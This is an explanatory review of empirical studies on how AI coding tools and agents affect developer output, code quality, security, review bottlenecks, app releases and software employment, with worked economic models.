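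Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests that received a careful human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before volume began to rise. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Average waiting times recovered mainly because fewer requests went through careful human review.

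Quality did not visibly decline. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. They opened more bug fixes within a week, but they also opened more pull requests of every kind.

These results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they are a weak test of slower damage. People revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it, and those who read less of the code have fewer chances to notice. The merge rate is an even weaker check because the company had changed who decides what to merge. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to change in a few years.

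### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in a rollout that took off in January 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Emerson Murphy-Hill and two Microsoft colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers had used Copilot in their editors for several years, so this gain is on top of any from the older tools.

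The difficulty is that busier engineers tried the tools first. Those who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. Coworkers' use mattered even more. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were already using it as when none were.

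To separate the tools' effect from these differences, the researchers built a forecast of what adopters would have done without them:

1. They took active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 and calculated their average number of merged pull requests per day.
2. They drew a sample of active engineers who never used either tool, divided it randomly into ten groups and calculated the same average for each.
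3. From 461 days of earlier data, a statistical model learned how the adopters' daily average moved with those of the ten groups.
4. They fed the model the ten groups' figures for January to April 2026. It then forecast what the adopters would have merged had the old relationship continued.

The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than forecast, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. A constant difference between adopters and the comparison groups, such as adopters always merging twice as many pull requests, would not bias this result because the forecast would account for it. A company-wide deadline or holiday would not bias it either.

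The researchers ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. So the adopters were not already pulling ahead in the autumn. But a change that began in January and affected only the adopters, such as a large new project, would distort the estimate, and this test can't detect it. The comparison group may also be unusual, since its members avoided both tools for four months while their colleagues took them up.

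A second analysis compared the same engineers across different weeks. In weeks when they used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks without one, and in weeks with five or more days of use they merged 50% more. This comparison avoids bias from differences between adopters and others, but the type of work can still bias it, because people may use agents most in weeks when they have many small changes to make.

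The gain lasted for the four months of the study. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference well within the margin of error. The newest and longest-serving engineers gained more than those in between. The gain was 25% in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks when they used Claude Code. The researchers note that their employer owns the maker of Copilot CLI, and suggest that engineers may use the two tools for different tasks. They did not measure the quality of the additional code.

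### A wider sample from GitHub

Evidence from two companies with plenty of money for AI may not apply to other programmers. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, studied more than 30 million commits to open-source Python projects by about 160,000 developers in six countries. The data cover 2019 through 2024, so they include autocomplete tools and chatbots but end before coding agents came into general use.

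The developers' accounts don't show who used AI, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions, the small named blocks that make up programs. They took functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second model write a new function from the description. This gave them pairs of human and AI functions that did much the same thing. Applying the classifier to real commits, they estimated that 29% of US developers' new Python functions were AI-written at the end of 2024, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India.

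Daniotti et al. then compared each developer's output in different quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone. Moving from no AI-written functions to the US average of 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in quarterly commits. All of that gain came from experienced programmers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no significant change, although the newest GitHub users had AI write 37% of their functions and the most experienced only 27%. Daniotti et al. think experienced programmers may be quicker to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

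Measurement error partly explains why the estimated effect is small. If the classifier wrongly shows a developer's AI share jumping from 20% to 40% in a quarter, her output won't change with it, which pulls the estimate towards zero. The researchers found that correcting for such errors raised their estimates substantially. They also counted commits, whose value is unknown, and left code quality for later work.

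Studies disagree about who benefits from AI. The Copilot trials suggested that newer staff gained most, Daniotti et al. found gains only for experienced programmers, and the company with the doubling target saw similar gains at most levels. One reason may be that they measure different kinds of experience, such as years on GitHub, years at one employer or job grade. A senior engineer who has just joined a company knows how to judge code but not how the company's software works, and AI may help more with understanding the software than with judging code.

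### Speed and quality in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied what happened to code after projects adopted Cursor. They found 806 open-source GitHub projects containing Cursor settings files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it and followed both groups until August 2025.

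The projects' commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, then returned to normal. The average change over the whole period was not distinguishable from zero. Lines added rose several-fold at first and by 29% on average.

The effects on quality lasted longer. The researchers measured them with SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns. Its warnings about reliability, security and maintainability rose by 30% after adoption. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Nesting one condition inside another within a loop, for example, raises the score.

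Much of this comes from having more code. A project that grows from 10,000 lines with 100 warnings to 13,000 lines with 130 has 30% more warnings, but the same number per line. After adjusting for project size, the researchers found that Cursor had no separate effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects, so part of the increase in complexity seems to come from how the AI tool writes code.

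Complicated code also slowed the projects down later, but that does not explain why the speed-up ended so soon. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. More likely, people stopped using it. Volunteers can drop a frustrating tool whenever they like, and the gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

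Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to coding agents, which most of the projects in their sample adopted in the spring and summer of 2025. They counted a project as an adopter from its first pull request by an agent, and they separated projects that had earlier used an AI editor from those with no sign of one:

| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor (401 projects) | AI editor came first (117 projects) |
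|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agents seem to have sped up only the projects that were new to AI, while complexity rose in both groups. But the second group is small, with only 73 projects for comparison. Its complexity was already significantly higher two months before the agents arrived, so they can't have caused all of the increase. Three researchers on the doubling-target study also worked on one or both of these open-source studies, and all three studies use similar methods, so an error in the approach could affect them all.

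### Whether other people can extend the code

Warnings and complexity scores are useful only if they predict trouble for someone. A direct test is to measure how long a new developer takes to change AI-assisted code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Echoes of AI*, in two phases with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, working with AI or by hand as they preferred. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 new developers a solution written with or without an AI assistant, which they had to extend without AI. This design avoids the usual difficulty in comparing code quality, because the developers doing the second task have no stake in how the first was done.

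The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

This result is not strong evidence that the two kinds of code are equally easy to maintain. The researchers had calculated that they would need 128 people in the second phase but had only 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025. Participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent.

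It also tested one extension to a small program. In the first phase, four people who used AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody working by hand added more than 660. One person can read an unnecessarily long solution to a small task in an afternoon. If every change to a large program is two or three times as long as it needs to be, the program may become hard to maintain, and a test of this kind would not show that.

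### Security flaws

A security flaw can do far more damage than untidy code, and the program may work normally until somebody exploits it. AI tools produce many such flaws. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a security test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-generated samples failed, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 files in public GitHub repositories that developers had attributed to AI. Of these files, 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of security mistakes, and the rates were highest for Python.

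The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the rate for people doing the same work. Many laboratory tests deliberately set tasks that are easy to get wrong, such as handling a password, while ordinary files often contain nothing to attack. The programming language also matters. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists earlier studies in which about 27% of Copilot's code in three languages had vulnerabilities, compared with at least 62% of the code that nine models wrote in C, where programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves.

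It is well established that AI-generated code often contains vulnerabilities, but it is less clear whether it contains more than human code, because few researchers have compared AI and human code that does the same job. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes the evidence on security as fragmented and the direct comparisons as small. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an early experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure. Similar experiments have had mixed results, according to the Cursor study by He and colleagues, and most tested tools that are now several generations old.

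If the rate of flaws per line stays the same, a company that merges three times as much code also merges about three times as many flaws. The fall in careful human review at the company with the doubling target is therefore worrying, even though its revert rate stayed flat. Automated reviewers may catch some of these flaws, but the study did not measure how many.

### Why the results differ

Gains in speed lasted for at least four months at Microsoft and for about two in the Cursor projects. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools partly explain the difference. It probably also depends on who keeps using the tool. If ten volunteers on a project each work 50% faster in the first month and seven then give up the tool, the project's gain falls to 15%, even though the other three are still 50% faster. Companies can pay for licences, offer training and set targets, which gives their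 staff more reason to persist.

How long researchers track code also affects what they learn about its quality. Checking for bug fixes within two weeks catches a button that crashes the app but misses a poor choice about how a budgeting app stores dates, which may cause no problems until the company starts selling in another country a year later. Code complexity is an early but imperfect sign of such problems.

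Old code is harder for AI tools to work with, but age may be a proxy for other factors. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the projects that sped up were slightly older than those that did not, with a median age of about three years against two and a half, but they were much smaller and less popular. A popular project has more users who depend on its present behaviour and more people who must agree to a change, and an agent that writes code quickly doesn't reduce either number.

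Who reviews the code varies just as widely. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, so the person who accepted the AI's code was probably often the only one to read it. At the company with the doubling target, most changes had an automated review and about two-thirds had a human one. These reviews may have prevented the kind of deterioration that the open-source studies found, but nobody has run the same SonarQube scan on that company's code.

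Researchers also count different things as defects. A warning marks a possible problem, and some are false alarms. Complexity makes code harder to read, which matters less if agents do most of the reading. A revert undoes a change after somebody notices a problem with it. Attackers may never exploit a security weakness. None of these studies counted failures that customers would complain about, such as crashes, lost data or outages.

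## Why more code has not meant as much more software

Developers at Microsoft, and at the company that ordered a doubling, produced many more pull requests after they took up coding agents. But a pull request comes before the software is released. Demirer and colleagues measured developers' output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, and found that the gain shrank at nearly every step. Over the three generations of tools, commits rose by 40%, then 140%, then 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by about 50%, and releases rose by about 30%.

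### From 17 times the code to 1.3 times the releases

The researchers first had to identify who was using AI. For autocomplete, they used Microsoft's records of people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when it offered only autocomplete. They identified agent users partly from traces in public code. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, so they counted a developer as a user from the day she first committed one. Codex puts its work on branches whose names begin with "codex/", and GitHub's own agent opens pull requests from a recognisable account. Together with Microsoft's records of who used agents in Copilot, these traces gave a sample of more than 100,000 developers.

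To measure the gain, the researchers divided each developer's weekly output by her average over the 11 weeks before adoption, did the same for her match from a year earlier, and subtracted the match's result from hers. If she goes from 4 commits a week to 9 and her match goes from 4 to 5, her output is 2.25 times its old level and the match's is 1.25 times, so the estimated gain is 100%. The main figures come from weeks 21 to 30 because people try out a new tool in an initial burst. Users of supervised agents, for example, made 259% more commits in their first week.

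Developers had no commits from agents that work alone before they adopted one, so the researchers measured these agents differently, expressing the agents' commits as a share of the developer's earlier output.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
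| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the other three. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent figures from people who started in 2025, so the 180% increase in commits combines separate comparisons. The researchers did not follow one group of developers through all three steps.

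Agents working alone are an exception to the downward pattern at one stage. They added more to pull requests than to commits because they open pull requests themselves. They can't publish releases, and the researchers could not separate their effect on releases from that of supervised agents.

The release figure is the least reliable in the table. Demirer and colleagues credited a developer with a release whenever a project she had committed to in the previous twelve weeks published one, even if someone else published it. A developer who starts contributing to more projects is therefore credited with more releases, even if no project publishes more often. The release analysis also excluded developers with no releases before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. It included 2,800 of the roughly 17,300 Claude Code users in the commit analysis.

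All of these figures are averages of individual percentages, which give a weekend programmer the same weight as a very busy one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output has risen by only about 11%. Less active developers did gain the most, with supervised agents raising commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Releases did not rise at all among the tenth of developers who had been credited with the most. The 30% is therefore the average gain per developer, and their total releases probably rose by less.

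### Could busy periods explain the gains?

Some of the gain might come from people picking up new tools at the start of busy periods. To see how much, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that adds collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and developers adopt it by adding a file to a project, much as they do with Claude Code.

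Both products led to a spike in commits that faded within about five weeks. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero, while Docker users ended up making 23% more commits. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, subtracting it would still leave an 86% gain in commits from supervised agents.

The same subtraction shrinks the effect on releases much more. Docker users had 12% more releases, compared with 10% for autocomplete users and 20% for users of supervised agents, so subtracting the Docker figure leaves no increase for autocomplete and about 8% for supervised agents. This subtracts too much, since Docker makes software easier to ship and probably does raise releases. Still, the evidence that AI tools led developers to write more code is far stronger than the evidence that the tools led to more releases.

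The timing of the gains also suggests that they came from better tools rather than practice. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. Early autocomplete users, whose tool ran on the same model throughout the period, showed no such rise. If the gain had come from practice, it would have grown in both groups.

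The results from Demirer and colleagues do not closely match those of the randomised trials of Copilot, though the trials' confidence intervals are wide enough that the two may still agree. For autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues found gains of 36% in commits and 11% in pull requests, while the trials' combined estimates were about 14% for commits and 26% for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues describe their 36% as consistent with the trials' 26%, but the first figure is for commits and the second is for pull requests.

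AI tools also tend to write longer code than people do, which would inflate the first two rows of the table even if developers did no extra work. The researchers accept this for lines and files, but argue that it can't explain the gains in commits or pull requests. If developers were just splitting the same work into more commits, each commit would be smaller after adoption, and the researchers found that commits did not get smaller.

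### The arithmetic of a weak link

Economists use the term "weak link" for the idea that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Demirer and colleagues built a model of software production around this idea. Each stage in the model combines two inputs, the output of the stage below and the effort that people or AI tools put in. For pull requests, the inputs are commits and the work of combining, describing and reviewing them.

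Suppose a tool raises the output of one stage and nobody puts in more effort at the next. The next stage then grows by

*G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the factor by which the lower stage's output grows. If the amount of code doubles, *A* is 2.
- *G* is the factor by which the next stage grows as a result.
- *θ* (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the next stage depends on the one below. With *θ* at 0.5, a 1% increase in code would raise the next stage by about 0.5%.
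- *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce effort. At 0 it can't at all, and the two have to grow together.
- *ρ* (rho) is only a convenient way of writing *σ*. It is negative when *σ* is below 1.

Suppose *θ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.25, the researchers' estimate of *σ*. Then *ρ* = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If the code doubles, *A^ρ* = 2^(−3) = 0.125, and the bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.21, so twice the code yields 21% more output at the next stage. If the code grows without limit, *A^ρ* shrinks to zero and the bracket falls to 0.5. Raising that to the same power gives 1.26, so more code can increase output at the next stage by at most 26%.

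In the budgeting app, the developer's agent might produce ten spreadsheet buttons in an afternoon, but her colleague can still read only so many changes before going home. Other values of *σ* give very different answers, with *θ* still at 0.5:

| *σ* | Code doubles | Code grows tenfold | Code without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.5 | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +39% | +155% | +700% |
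| 1 | +41% | +216% | no limit |

At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *G = A^θ*, so doubling the code multiplies *G* by 2^0.5, a 41% increase. The rows are fairly close together for a doubling, so the value of *σ* mattered less when tools were weak. As agents make code very easy to produce, *σ* becomes the main thing to know.

### How the researchers estimated the two numbers

Demirer and colleagues estimated *θ* and *σ* from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines. They started from its 228% gain in lines, ran the formula through the five later stages and chose the values that came closest to the measured gains. The best fit was *θ* ≈ 0.75 and *σ* ≈ 0.25. These values give:

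| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% |

With the same two numbers, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9.5%, almost exactly what the formula gives for the 228% that autocomplete delivered. If the model is right, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain in releases that faster typing could bring. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which the model can explain only if they also help with later work. They also exceeded its predictions for files, commits and pull requests, which is consistent with their editing whole sets of files and helping to describe and check changes.

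The model fits decently for one so simple, but this is not strong evidence that *σ* is 0.25. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the estimate suggestive. They fitted two parameters to five data points and assumed that both parameters are the same at every stage, although turning lines into files is very different from publishing a release. The low value of *σ* comes mostly from the steep drop between lines and files. If some of the extra lines were padding, the real gain in code was smaller, the drop was less steep and *σ* is higher. Docker users showed a similar drop, from 183% more lines to 23% more commits, with no AI involved.

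The formula also assumes that effort at the later stages stays fixed, but a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on reviewing. If that effort grows by a factor *E*, the second term becomes *(1 − θ)E^ρ*. In the example with *θ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 0.25, doubling the code raised output by 21%. If people also put 50% more effort into the later stages, output rises by 68%, and if they put in twice as much, it doubles. The estimates of *σ* and *θ* therefore describe what happens while people go on working much as before, and companies that reorganise could do better.

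### More new apps, no more use

Beyond the number of releases, it also matters whether anyone uses the software. Merged pull requests and new public projects across GitHub rose steadily from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster from early 2025, with pull requests accelerating more than projects. By early 2026, Claude Code alone had signed over 5% of all public commits.

Demirer and colleagues then collected monthly records from four places where people get software. Apple's App Store had 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. On Google Play, the monthly number had fallen for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, but has since recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though the rise began in 2024, before agents were in general use. The number on SourceForge,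 an older site for desktop programs, did not change.

The researchers added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by downloads for most stores and by ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. Total use did not rise in any of the four stores. It stayed roughly level on Apple and Google, and continued an earlier fall for Chrome extensions. A larger share of new apps also attracted almost no users. The share of Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

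One explanation is that the additional apps are poor. Writing the code is only part of making something people want, and the testing, polishing and reworking that follow may take as long as ever. Faster coding also changes which projects people start. Someone who needs 300 hours to build an app will do it only if she expects many users, but if it takes 20 hours, she may be happy with a few dozen. The typical new app would then have fewer users even if AI wrote excellent code.

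The other explanation is that good new apps are hard to find. People discover software through search rankings, recommendations and friends, and these channels don't expand when developers work faster. Someone who likes her budgeting app isn't looking for another, however good. If discovery is merely slow, apps released in 2025 should gain users in their second and third years, but the data end in May 2026, too early to show this. The researchers can't tell the two explanations apart, and both may be true.

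Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit of any kind. They rule out both a few big hits and many small successes, because either would have raised total use. They also rule out that people switched to apps that suit them better, since more new apps are failing to reach even a small audience. They cite evidence that AI-written niche books on Amazon, by contrast, did add value for readers.

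That last step is weaker than the rest. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least 10 ratings fell from about 21% to 14%. At those rates, a 50% rise in new apps leaves the number that reach 10 ratings unchanged, and a doubling raises it by a third. Apple's monthly total of new apps has at least doubled since early 2025, so more apps may be finding a small audience than before. If each takes a few users from an established rival, total use would not change. Ratings are also a poor measure of value. An app that a club's treasurer built for its forty members may save them a lot of trouble and never get a rating.

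### Finished work inside 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies work inside companies, most of which does not appear in app stores. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, with data on code, meetings, staffing, AI use and teams' task lists.

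Security checks, legal approval and pilots delayed adoption at some firms more than at others, so Chen and Stratton could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Autocomplete and chat tools made little difference. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who never opened the tool.

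To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted issues resolved in Jira, a program for tracking tasks. At these firms, an issue is normally resolved when its code is running in the product. They also counted completed epics, groups of issues that make up a whole feature or project. Neither measure rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

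Code review seems to account for much of the gap. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Jellyfish also suggests other possible reasons. Teams may use the time they save to write extra tests or tidy old code, which wouldn't show up in a count of features, and cautious companies may be using AI to fix minor bugs instead of building the features customers are waiting for. Jellyfish sells tools for finding such problems, so it has a commercial interest, but these explanations are plausible and the data don't rule them out.

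Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data to August. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new estimates, which cover 655 firms:

| After adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | not significant, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |

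The new estimate for resolved issues is above the old upper limit. The two versions cover different sets of firms, so they are not strictly comparable, but the change suggests that some of the gain has begun to reach finished work as tools have improved. Most of the gain still does not reach finished work, since resolved issues rose 13.7% while pull requests rose 35.7%, a pass-through of about 38%.

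The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56%. Reviewers took longer both to start and to complete each review, and they left 39% more comments. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into review. At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, He and colleagues found that AI tools took over much of the extra reviewing. Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to approve changes without reading them, but concedes that the typical firm did the opposite. Woodruff also notes that the paper has no data on outages and that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

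### Employment at the same companies

Chen and Stratton also counted the people who listed each firm as their employer on LinkedIn and the engineers active in the Jellyfish data. In the August version, neither number changed significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and of more than 13.8% in engineering employment.

The results set only a loose limit on the loss of engineering jobs. If agents led a firm with 1,000 employees, 200 of them engineers, to cut 27 engineers, engineering employment would fall by 13.5% and total employment by 2.7%, both within the limits. The tighter estimate for the whole firm therefore does little to rule out a serious loss of engineering jobs. The results do rule out a collapse, such as firms dismissing a quarter of their engineers within months of adopting agents.

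The comparison also can't detect anything that affected all the firms equally. If managers everywhere hired less because they expected AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters would have shrunk together, with no difference between them. The comparison would miss losses at firms outside the sample too, such as a small software supplier whose customers now write their own tools.

### What could loosen the limit

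In the model, a tool's effect on releases depends heavily on which stage of the process it improves. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise pull requests by about 20% and releases by 9.5%. A tool that directly helped developers complete 20% more pull requests would therefore increase releases as much as one that gave them unlimited code.

Review could become faster if AI did more of it or if the code needed less of it. In the model, the useful output of an autonomous tool is limited by how fast people can check its work, so halving the checking each change needs doubles the number of changes one reviewer can handle. The limit at the review stage disappears only when nobody has to check the work, and even then the other stages that involve people still limit total output.

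By the time of Chen and Stratton's November version, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In 83% of cases the reviewer already knew the code. Even skilled new employees lack that knowledge at first, and a tool with access only to the files can't supply it. Demirer similarly thinks AI can clear bottlenecks as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, according to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* He also suggests smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it.

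Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years with their own model. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341%. These are model results, not forecasts. Woodruff worries about how companies will respond to the larger number. A firm can shorten its approval times by making changes smaller and improving its tests, or by letting one AI model approve another's work without a person reading it. Both would look the same in the kind of data Jellyfish collects, at least until something broke.

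## How cheaper code can raise or lower the demand for developers

Companies employ developers because they want software. A tool that makes developers more productive lets a company build the same software with fewer of them, but it also makes each program cost less, so customers may want more programs and companies may need more developers. Measuring how much faster developers work does not show which effect is larger.

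People who expect the second effect to win often cite Jevons's paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that more efficient steam engines needed less coal for the same work, but coal consumption rose because so many new uses became affordable. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the same can happen to labour only if buyers respond strongly to lower prices and the technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

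### Employment and the price of software

Economists measure the response of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, links it to employment in an industry. Applied to software features, with an elasticity ε (epsilon) that stays constant, the argument runs as follows:

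1. A developer earns a monthly wage *w* and produces *A* features a month, so each feature costs *w/A*.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the cost, so *p = w/A*.
3. Customers buy a quantity proportional to *p^(−ε)*. With a fixed wage, this quantity grows in line with *A^ε*.
4. The number of developers needed is the quantity divided by *A*, so employment changes in line with *A^ε / A = A^(ε−1)*.

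Suppose 100 developers produce 100 features a month, and AI raises *A* by a factor of 1.3. That is about the gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimated for all AI coding tools together. The price of a feature falls by 23%, and 77 developers could now produce the original 100 features. What happens to jobs depends on how many more features customers buy:

| ε | Features bought | Developers needed | Change in employment |
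|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 114 | 88 | −12% |
| 1 | 130 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 169 | 130 | +30% |

Here, *A* is the gain in software that reaches customers, not in lines of code, so bottlenecks in review and release reduce the effect on jobs, whether positive or negative. If agents doubled the amount of software that reaches customers, employment would fall by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5 and double at an elasticity of 2.

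### What the simple case assumes

The price of a budgeting app covers hosting, customer support, advertising and managers as well as developers' pay. If developers' pay makes up a share *s* of the price and the other costs stay the same, a 1% gain in productivity cuts the price by only *s*%. With a price elasticity of demand of ε, customers then buy *sε*% more, while each feature takes 1% less labour, so employment changes by *sε* − 1 per cent. Employment rises only if ε is greater than 1/*s*, which means the elasticity must exceed 2 if *s* is a half and 4 if *s* is a quarter.

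If developers account for half the price of software (*s* = 0.5), a 30% productivity gain cuts their employment by 2% at an elasticity of 2, instead of raising it by 30% as it would if they accounted for the whole price. Employment falls slightly because the gain also shrinks developers' share of the price to about 43%, which raises the elasticity needed for employment to grow. At an elasticity of 3, employment rises by 11%. The share is probably higher for software that companies write for their own staff, because it needs no advertising or sales team. The share would matter less if AI also made support and advertising cheaper.

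The formula also treats AI as free. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of $13 per developer per active day for Claude Code, or $150 to $250 a month, which is small next to a salary. Heavy use costs more. The company that ordered a doubling of output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, when AI was raising output by at least 46%. If a developer there cost $12,000 a month, the cost of a pull request would have fallen by 27%, compared with 32% if the tool had been free. Employment would then rise only if the elasticity were above about 1.2. Developers also spend time writing specifications for agents, 45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature, but a good measure of *A* already includes that time.

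Wages would also change. If companies want more developers and few are available, part of the gain goes into higher pay, which keeps software prices up and limits hiring. If they want fewer, pay may fall, which would save some jobs.

Competition may also fail to bring prices down, so cheaper code doesn't automatically mean cheaper software. A company that keeps its price the same after a 30% productivity gain sells no more than before and needs 23% fewer developers. In *AI is inflationary for software prices*, Hwang (2025) argues that software companies have been raising prices, though this is a newsletter writer's impression, and a higher price may buy a better product.

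Software fits the formula less neatly than cloth or steel because a finished program costs almost nothing to copy. If a cheaper budgeting app attracts twice as many customers, the company doesn't need twice as many developers. The elasticity that matters for jobs is how many more new programs, features and fixes customers and companies order when software costs less to develop.

### Which tasks AI takes over

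The formula treats all developers as interchangeable. Economists who study automation usually look instead at the separate tasks within a job. A developer's job includes writing code, testing it, reviewing colleagues' changes and working out what customers need, and AI may take over some of these tasks but not others.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, express this as a simple identity. The labour a company needs from one group of workers, such as junior software engineers, is

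*L = mT / a*

where *T* is the company's total amount of software work, *m* is the share of it that the group does, and *a* is the amount of work each member of the group completes. Cheaper code may raise *T*. AI can also shift tasks from one group to another, which changes *m*, and it usually raises *a*, although time spent checking AI's mistakes can lower it.

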